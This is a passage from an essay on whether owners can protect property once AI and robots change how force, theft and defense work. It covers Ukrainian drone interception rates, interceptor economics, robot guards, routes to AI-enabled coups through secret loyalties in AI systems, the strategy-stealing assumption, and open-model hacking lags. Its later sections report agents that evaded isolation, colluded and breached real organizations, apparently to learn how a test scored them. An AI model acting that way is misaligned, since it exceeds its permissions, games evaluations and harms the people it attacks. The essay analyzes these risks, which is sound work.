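These cheap interceptors put Ukraine ahead for a few months. Kossov's *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* (2026) reports that Ukraine stopped 80.2 percent of drones in December 2025 and 90 percent in March. Then Russia began launching a faster, jet-powered Shahed in large numbers. Texty's *A war of drones* (2026) reports that Russia launched about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and that the gap between launches and interceptions began to widen. The September figures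 below come from UNN's *the interception rate of jet-powered "Shaheds" currently stands at 55%* (2026) and the November ones from UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

| Period in 2026 | Jet Shaheds stopped | Other drones stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September | 55% | Over 90% | UNN |
| October | 66% | 89% | Delo.ua |
| November 22–28 | 77% | 91% | UA.News |

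Ukrainian officials supplied all these figures, and the other drones in the November row include unarmed decoys. That week, a jet drone was about two and a half times as likely to get through as the others. If jet drones carry the same explosives as the others, they are better value for Russia only when they cost less than two and a half times as much.

The advantage shifted from one side to the other at least once within a year, so a ratio measured in March was a poor guide to the ratio in July. Bono's model of attackers who wear down a defense fits this better than a model with a fixed θ.

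AI has played only a small part in this war so far. A Ukrainian commander quoted by Air Force Times in March said that his pilots mostly steered by hand because the AI features sometimes didn't work. The war therefore provides more evidence about cheap drones than about AI. Better AI could let one person direct many interceptors, but also many attack drones.

### Why the price ratio misleads

An interceptor that costs 85 times as much as the drone it targets can still be worth firing. Modern War Institute's *The Indispensable Interceptor*, by an American air defense officer, argues that the interceptor's cost should be compared with the loss it prevents. In an example from Delo.ua, a hit would do $2 million of damage and an extra layer of defense cuts the chance of a hit from 20 to 15 percent, so the layer saves an average of $100,000 per attack. It is worth having if it costs less than that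 per attack, whatever the attacker paid for the drone.

The cheapest defense can also carry the most risk. CSIS's *Cost and Value in Air and Missile Defense Intercepts* describes an American destroyer that used its rapid-firing gun against a missile in the Red Sea. The bullets probably cost less than the missile, but the missile got within a mile of a $2 billion ship. Guns, jamming equipment and radars are reusable, so their cost per drone depends on how often drones come. A gun that never fires may still have deterred an attack, but a comparison of prices doesn't include that benefit.

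But a defender can run out of interceptors before running out of money. According to an internal analysis seen by Bloomberg News and cited in NDTV's *Iran's Missile Math*, Qatar's Patriot missiles would last four days at the rate it was firing them, although Qatar's government responded publicly to the report. Cheap interceptors also do little against the fastest weapons. CSIS's *A Tale of Two Strategic Attacks* (2026) reports that Ukraine has stopped only 10.2 percent of ballistic missiles in 2026.

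Air defense makes sense for houses only because it covers everyone underneath, since nobody would fire a $3 million missile just to save one $300,000 house. Delo.ua puts the cost of a system for a large industrial site at $250,000 to $500,000 or more. If one such system could cover a neighborhood of 1,000 households, each would pay $250 to $500 or more, plus a share of the running costs. The neighbors would have to buy it together or have a government buy it, because it would also protect anyone who refused to pay.

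### Guards made of software

Societies already put a lot of labor into guarding things and people. The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev call this "guard labor" and count police, private guards, soldiers and others who provide security or impose discipline at work. In a passage quoted by the economics website Econlib, they estimate that roughly one in four American workers does guard labor, which is four times the share in 1890 and more than twice the share in Sweden. Petach and Wilson (2024), in *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States*, found that guard labor rose from 19.5 percent of the labor force in 1950 to 29.4 percent in 2017.

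These figures don't measure the cost of protecting property, because they include people who supervise other workers. But they suggest that a society's need for guards depends on more than the price of locks. Jayadev found in *Estimating Guard Labor* that countries with more inequality, more political conflict and less legitimate governments had more guard labor. It isn't clear which causes which, but if a few people owned most of an AI economy, they might want many more guards than owners have now.

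Machines could supply force cheaply, but so far they supply little of it. Delo.ua reports that automated gun turrets had destroyed more than 60 targets by late October under a Ukrainian program that lets private companies join in air defense. In the United States, companies rent out wheeled robots that patrol car parks and shopping centers, but these mostly record video and alert a person. Neither kind of machine is close to being able to evict a family or hold a building against its owner.

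A human guard can take a bribe, fall asleep or refuse an order. A robot guard has different weaknesses, because it obeys whoever controls its software. That might be the homeowner, but it might also be the manufacturer that sends the updates, a government that can give the manufacturer orders, or a thief who has broken into the manufacturer's servers. Even a robot perfectly aligned with its user may not protect the family paying for it, because the user it is aligned with may be someone else.

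Identical machines also share the same flaws, so they can all fail at once. Suppose a burglar has a 5 percent chance of bribing any one guard. If he must bribe three guards who decide independently, his chance is about 0.01 percent. But if he has a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw that defeats a guard robot, his chance against three identical robots is still 5 percent. An owner could reduce this risk by buying robots from different makers or keeping a lock that no software can open.

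A company that owned a hundred thousand security robots would have an army, which it could use to protect its own warehouses or seize other people's. Governments can limit private armies partly because large numbers of armed employees are hard to hide and may refuse criminal orders. Robots would remove at least the second obstacle, because they would follow those orders.

### Rulers who need fewer people

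The state needs force to protect owners from gangs and private armies, and it could use the same force to rob them. Owners have some protection against this because a ruler needs other people's cooperation. To confiscate property or ignore an election, a ruler needs soldiers to obey, officials to do the paperwork and workers to keep the economy running, and any of these groups can refuse.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check by replacing the people whose cooperation rulers need. They describe three ways this could give a small group the power to take over:

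- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them alone.
- Somebody could build a secret loyalty into AI systems during development, so that they serve that person even after an army or a ministry adopts them.
- A few people in an AI company or a government could keep the best systems to themselves and use them for weapons design, planning, persuasion and hacking.

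These advantages could help someone seize power without a military coup. *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes two other routes: a private group could build its own AI-controlled forces, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle the limits on his power. Property owners might find the elected leader hardest to resist, because he could change the law and then take their property legally.

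An unlawful order could be much less likely to be carried out if it needs many people's cooperation. As a rough example, if the order has to go through 100 officers and each has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them obey is about 0.6 percent. If one AI system controls all 100 units, there is only one decision, and the chance of obedience could be close to 100 percent.

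Real officers watch what the others do and fear punishment, so they don't decide independently. The Bolsheviks found enough people to requisition peasants' grain, and American soldiers forced the Cherokees off their land. The state's need for human cooperation has therefore been an unreliable protection, especially for groups that soldiers didn't sympathize with. Losing that protection would be most dangerous for owners whom the army would have refused to rob.

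Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to write and enforce rules against misuse, check their systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, increase oversight of leading developers, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Each safeguard has a weak point. A rule that AI soldiers must obey the law fails if a leader can rewrite the law. Auditors may miss a loyalty that a skilled developer has hidden in an AI, and Davidson and colleagues say such loyalties are hard to detect. Using several suppliers helps if somebody who corrupts one gets only part of the army, but it helps much less if all the robots take orders from the same president. Sharing the best AI more widely makes it harder for one group to dominate, but it could also give thieves better hacking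 tools.

Armies still need people, such as the Ukrainian pilots, to build, repair, load and steer their machines, and a strike by mechanics could stop a robot army too. That's a good reason to doubt that a coup like this could happen soon, but a weaker reason to delay rules about who commands the robots, because those rules will be easier to pass while rulers still need people's help.

Machines could also make coups harder. Human soldiers have carried out many coups. If an army's AI systems reliably refused to fire on a parliament or seize homes without a court order, and several independent bodies could confirm this, they might protect owners better than frightened young soldiers would. The outcome depends on who writes the systems' rules and who can check them, so the problem is as much political as technical.

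### A household facing an army

A household's defensive agent can't hold off soldiers. It could perhaps strengthen the doors and alert the neighbors. If this made the house $10,000 more expensive to seize, it would deter a gang that expected to make $5,000, but it would do little to deter a state taking a $300,000 house.

The agent could still warn the family early, record what happened so that they can claim the house back under a later government, or move some of their savings abroad while this is still legal. Agents could also help thousands of families organize a strike or a tax boycott. Strikes and tax boycotts work only while the state needs people's labor or money, and a government with machine soldiers and an economy run by AI might need neither.

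If local authorities controlled physical security, as Buterin's precondition requires, a president who wanted to confiscate houses would have to win over or defeat many local police forces instead of giving one order. Even forces that would lose a battle could delay the confiscation, which might give courts, voters or parts of the army time to react.

Finnveden's doubt that local police could stand up to a national military still applies, and the gap in strength could grow if the national government had much better AI. Local forces can also rob people themselves. Suppose a country has 50 of them, each with a 1 percent chance a year of turning on the owners it should protect. The chance that at least one does so each year is about 39 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single, equally trustworthy national force. But any one family's risk is 1 percent either way. If one local force turned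 on its owners, most families in the country would keep their houses, and those who lost theirs might find an insurer that could still pay, a court outside the area or another town to move to.

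## Whether equal access to aligned agents keeps each owner's share

A household's agent can't hold off an army, but humans together still own nearly everything, and they might be able to keep it if every owner had an aligned agent as capable as any hostile AI. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, examined an argument for this in "The strategy-stealing assumption" (2019), drawing on earlier work by Jessica Taylor.

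He supposes that unaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent. Humans could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI. If each group also gains influence as effectively as the AI does, each of the 100 players can expect to end up with 1 percent of all influence, so humans would together keep 99 percent.

The strategy-stealing assumption, which takes its name from game theory, is that any strategy open to an unaligned AI has an equally good counterpart open to humans with similar resources and aligned AI. If an AI that wants to make paperclips starts by building up a fortune, a human group can have its own AI do the same and decide later what to do with the money. An equally capable aligned AI could work out similar plans for itself, so nobody has to watch the unaligned AI and copy its moves.

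### A share on average

Taylor's theorem, in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*, covers games in which players divide a fixed prize under rules that treat them all alike. A coalition with two thirds of the players can expect at least two thirds of the prize if it knows how the others will play. It splits into two groups, each as large as the opposition, and both use the opposition's strategy, so all three groups have the same expected share. With 99 percent of the players, as in Christiano's example, the coalition splits into 99 groups.

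A minority has no such guarantee. In one kind of game Taylor considers, everyone picks an action, and those who picked the most popular one share the prize. Suppose there are 100 players and 100 actions, and 51 of the players secretly agree on an action chosen at random. They always win, while each of the other 49 has a 1 percent chance of picking the same action. Together, those 49 can expect less than 1 percent of the prize, although they had the same options as everyone else.

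A single household is a very small minority. Humanity as a whole could keep 99 percent of all wealth even while some people used their aligned agents to rob everyone else.

The argument is also about average shares. If the first of 100 equal players to strike takes everything, each has a 1 percent chance of winning and so an average share of 1 percent, but 99 end up with nothing. A commenter on Christiano's essay made the related point that once one of two equally fast gunfighters has fired, the other gains nothing by copying him. Equal agents therefore protect what people actually own only if a first strike can't take everything, which depends on the offense-defense balance.

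### Advantages that humans can't copy

Christiano lists eleven ways the assumption could fail:

| Possible failure | Why humans might not match an unaligned AI |
|---|---|
| AI alignment | People may know how to build capable AI but not how to make it serve them |
| Later generations | People's values change from one generation to the next |
| Institutions | Companies and other institutions can pursue goals that nobody in them holds |
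| Human fragility | People need food, air and safety from disease, so an AI can threaten them more easily |
| Manipulation | Changing an owner's mind also changes what the owner's agent does |
| Uneven persuasion | Some values are easier to spread than others |
| Bargaining | A few agents can threaten to destroy what the majority wants to keep |
| Recklessness | Some agents will take risks that people won't |
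| Coordination | AIs with simple goals may find it easier to form coalitions |
| Simulations | If simulated civilizations matter a great deal, the best strategy could be very different |
| Other wants | People spend resources on things besides future influence |

Christiano considers alignment the most important of these. Several of the others apply to ordinary property too. In his bargaining example, agents with 1 percent of the resources threaten to destroy the world unless they get half. The agents with the other 99 percent want the world to survive, so they can't make the same threat. A gang that threatens to burn down a warehouse has a similar advantage over the warehouse's owner.

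The last item in the table could shrink human owners' share without any theft. Suppose humans start with 99 percent of all wealth, AIs start with 1 percent, and both earn 5 percent a year. If the AIs reinvest everything while humans spend four fifths of their returns, the AIs own about a third of all wealth after 100 years. Humans are then 2.7 times as rich as at the start, so they may not mind. But they could struggle if they have to bid against the AIs for land or energy.

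Christiano concludes that the strategy-stealing assumption isn't strictly true but is close enough to use as a starting point. He adds that a large majority has options besides matching a minority's strategy. For instance, it can tax those who save everything, or stop the minority from doing harm.

### Agents that defer to their owners

Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, objected that an aligned agent may inherit its user's mistakes. An agent that leaves long-term planning to a human will do worse than an unaligned AI that can plan with superhuman skill for its own goals, especially when hostile AIs are looking for human errors to exploit.

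Christiano replied that the human doesn't have to do the planning. A sensible user wants to become richer and stay in control of the money, and an agent can pursue that without knowing what the money is for. If the user would agree that other AIs are collecting more useful resources, the agent should collect those resources too.

Dai wasn't satisfied. He imagined playing chess against a superhuman AI and knowing that it was gaining a better position. The knowledge wouldn't help him unless he let his own AI choose all his moves.

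For most property, Christiano's reply seems good enough. Owners usually want to keep their house and savings, and an agent needs little guidance to work toward that. Dai's objection is stronger when the owner insists on making a mistake that the agent can prevent only by overruling him, such as sending money to a swindler. A hostile AI doesn't have this problem, because it has no owner for a swindler to deceive.

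### When good values are a handicap

In "Can goodness compete?", a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a further problem: some users' values could put them at a disadvantage even if every AI did exactly what its user wanted. His most extreme example is a "locust-like" agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. It might burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1 percent faster, which anyone who wanted to use the galaxy for something wouldn't do.

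Carlsmith distinguishes competition with locust-like agents from an arms race. Two countries building up weapons would both rather spend less, so they can gain from an agreement. Locust-like agents enjoy the waste, so others have nothing to offer them in return for stopping. He thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint on such competition, but he worries about the top-down control needed to enforce it.

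The problem might be smaller if defense has the advantage, because an owner who can defend a galaxy or a house with few resources doesn't need to grow as fast as a ruthless neighbor. One commenter on the talk guessed that defense is about 80 percent likely to have the advantage in space war, and that leaving locusts alone would then lose only around 20 percent of the future's value.

Honesty also puts an owner at a disadvantage. If two landlords have identical agents, the one who won't file baseless claims has fewer ways to get property. Courts and police reduce this disadvantage when they make dishonest strategies unprofitable, so they are still needed even if everyone has an agent.

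### Equal access, unequal strength

Owners may all have aligned agents without having equally good ones. In the contest model, if an owner's agent is half as effective, each unit of attack offsets twice as much defense, so θ doubles. For property worth 100:

| θ with the better agent | Owner's net | θ with an agent half as effective | Owner's net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90 | 0.2 | 80 |
| 0.4 | 60 | 0.8 | 31.25 |
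| 1 | 25 | 2 | 12.5 |

When θ is 0.4, the owner with the better agent spends 40 on defense, loses nothing to theft and has 60 left. The weaker agent doubles θ to 0.8, so its owner keeps only 62.5 percent of the property and has 31.25 left after paying for defense. When θ starts at 0.1, the same doubling leaves the owner only 10 worse off. A mediocre agent may therefore be good enough if defense has a large advantage.

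Two people can also get different results from the same model by running it for different lengths of time. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes hacking tests by Lyptus Research. Given 2 million tokens (the small units of text that models process), GPT-5.3 Codex could handle tasks that take a person 3.1 hours, and given 10 million, it could handle tasks that take 10.5 hours. So even if everyone has access to the best model, a thief who spends five times as much on running it may have a much stronger agent.

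### What a weaker agent costs in a negotiation

Negotiations between AI agents give some idea of how much money people lose by using a weaker agent, although a bad deal isn't theft. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had agents haggle over the prices of electronics, vehicles and real estate. Buyers with weak agents paid 1 to 2 percent more, and sellers with weak agents received 7 to 14 percent less, than when both sides had strong agents. If the same percentages applied to a $300,000 house, a weak agent would cost the buyer $3,000 to $6,000 or the seller $21,000 to $42,000.

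The comparison used only 39 cases in which every pair of agents reached a deal, and the models are now old. Some agents also ignored their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that can run on a home computer, went over its user's budget in almost 12 percent of cases, compared with less than 2 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded real belongings, including a snowboard and a broken bicycle, on behalf of 69 employees. The company also ran parallel markets in which some people got Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, and others got the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20.

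People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice, and rated their deals as no less fair than other people's. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The employees were trading small things with colleagues, so they had little reason to check. But an owner who can't tell that an agent is weak has no reason to replace it.

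Instructions and extra information may not make up for a weaker model. In Anthropic's experiment, telling an agent to bargain hard had no measurable effect. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of 13 negotiating agents, found that GPT-4o-mini gained little from being told more about the other side, because its main weakness was acting on the information. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that even capable agents could state what the other side wanted but didn't reliably use that knowledge to get a better deal. More capable models do seem safer, since *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that they gained more from deals and were better at avoiding contracts that left their side worse off.

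### How far open models lag behind

Open-weight models are the most obvious way to give everyone an agent, because anybody can download one and run it privately. But they trail the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on hacking tests as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

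The gap may have stopped closing. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind on hacking in October 2026. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in general ability for the first part of 2026. *How far behind are open models* warns that public tests make the gap look almost half its real size, perhaps because developers prepare their models for those tests.

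Lyptus Research estimates that open models are about 5.7 months behind the best closed models on hacking. It also found that the length of hacking task the best models can handle has doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024. On those figures, an open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model. A lag of a few months could matter a lot to an owner whose θ is already close to 0.5, although the open model wouldn't necessarily protect a bank account only half as well.

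Thieves who rely on open models face the same lag, but they may not need the best model. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six releases of Firefox at roughly $1,000 each, using security fixes that developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Open models can also be cheaper to run. AISI estimates that one attempt at its 32-step simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, though GLM-5.2 didn't get as far.

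### A head start and who controls it

Differential access gives defenders a capability before attackers have it, so they can use the lag to prepare. Anthropic's Project Glasswing works this way, and OpenAI's Daybreak program gives defenders access to its cyber capabilities.

A six-month head start is most useful to an organization that can act quickly. Mozilla can fix its browser and send the new version to users within weeks. A hospital system that takes more than a year to install a patch would still be installing the first one when thieves got similar tools. Households benefit mainly if their banks and software suppliers are among the selected defenders and use the time well.

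The companies that grant access also gain power over owners. AISI points out that developers of closed models can detect misuse, restrict who uses a model and withdraw it. They could use these powers to stop a thief or to cut off an honest owner whose property depends on the model.

A company that controls the best defense could charge owners much of what their property is worth. In the contest model, an owner with property worth 100 has 60 left when the best agent holds θ at 0.4, and 31.25 left when an agent half as effective holds it at 0.8. If the weaker agent were the only alternative, the owner would pay up to 28.75 for the better one. If a free open model could get θ down to 0.44, the owner would have 56 left without the better agent and would pay at most 4 for it. Open models can therefore protect people who never use them, by limiting what the leading companies can charge.

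Open models can also be useful in an emergency. Hugging Face used one during the break-in by OpenAI's agents, which The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* identifies as GLM-5.2. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in the article calls this overstated, because criminals can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Both points seem right, and they suggest that open models help skilled defenders much more than neglected ones.

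### Agents that broke in without orders

Equal access is of little use if the agents aren't aligned. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between July 11 and 13, 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, but OpenAI didn't find until July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the "OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report" (August 2026).

METR, which evaluates AI systems, described the agents' behavior in "Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration..." (August 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to understand how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

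Anadolu Agency (July 2026), in "Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests", reported that three Anthropic models had broken into real organizations during tests that the company had set up incorrectly. The earliest test took place in April.

These incidents don't show how often a household's agent would steal. The developers had asked the models to hack test systems, which is very different from paying bills, and OpenAI had reduced its agents' safeguards. But the developers could monitor their agents far more closely than a family could, and OpenAI still took a week after the attack to identify its own agents as responsible.

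Of the 1,200 agents, 700 took part in the attack, and thousands of messages passed between them, so their decisions were clearly not independent. If each agent had decided independently, a small tendency to misbehave would probably have produced only a few attackers. If defensive agents influenced one another in the same way, a million households could lose their protection at the same time.

### Millions of owners with the same provider

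A company that supplies the same defensive agent to millions of people can protect them cheaply, but one flaw in the agent can expose them all. A government can also order the company to freeze some customers' accounts, and the agents may comply even if their owners object. A bad update can do damage without anyone intending harm. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including some that airlines and hospitals relied on.

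A low average loss can hide how much owners could lose at once if they all use the same agent. Suppose a million households each have property worth $300,000 and use the same agent, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a failure that loses all of it. The average loss is only $30 per household per year, but a failure would cost $300 billion at once, and the households' insurers probably couldn't pay. If the households were split evenly among ten equally reliable agents from different companies, the average loss would be the same, but a single failure would cost $30 billion.

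Having ten companies helps much less if they all build on the same underlying model or, as Demski feared, train their models in similar ways. Similarly, if Christiano's 99 groups all used one company's agents, whoever controlled that company could defeat them as if they were a single group.

Companies can limit the damage from a bad update by sending it to 1 percent of customers first and waiting a few days before sending it to the rest. But this delays urgent security fixes, so customers would need a faster procedure for flaws that thieves are already using. An owner could also require a second agent from another company to approve large transfers.

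An open model running at home offers more protection against orders and unwanted updates, but the owner would have to accept a somewhat weaker agent and replace it as better ones appeared. A bank or registry could still freeze the property itself.

### When universal access could preserve the balance

Universal access to agents would keep owners secure only if the agents kept acting in their owners' interests after updates, after government orders to the provider, and after long contact with other agents. Owners would also need a choice of providers whose systems fail in different ways. Otherwise, giving everyone an agent could make property easier to take, because an attacker would need to take control of only one company.

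An owner's agent could be less effective than the thief's and still fully deter theft. If θ would be 0.1 with equally good agents, the owner's agent could be as little as one fifth as effective as the thief's before θ reached 0.5, the limit for full deterrence in the contest model. At that limit, the owner would spend half the property's value on defense, so a smaller gap would still be much better. If θ would already be 0.5 with equal agents, the owner's agent would have to be at least as effective as the thief's for full deterrence.

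Owners would also need time to respond, so it would have to be impossible for a single attack to take everything. They would have to act together against anyone strong enough to rob them one by one, because the guarantee in Taylor's theorem covers large coalitions but not a household on its own. And they would have to keep laws that stop dishonest strategies from being more profitable than honest ones.

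Owners could keep some kinds of property even if one or two of these conditions were not met. A family with a poor agent might still keep its house with a court's help, but the safety of its crypto wallet would depend much more on the agent.
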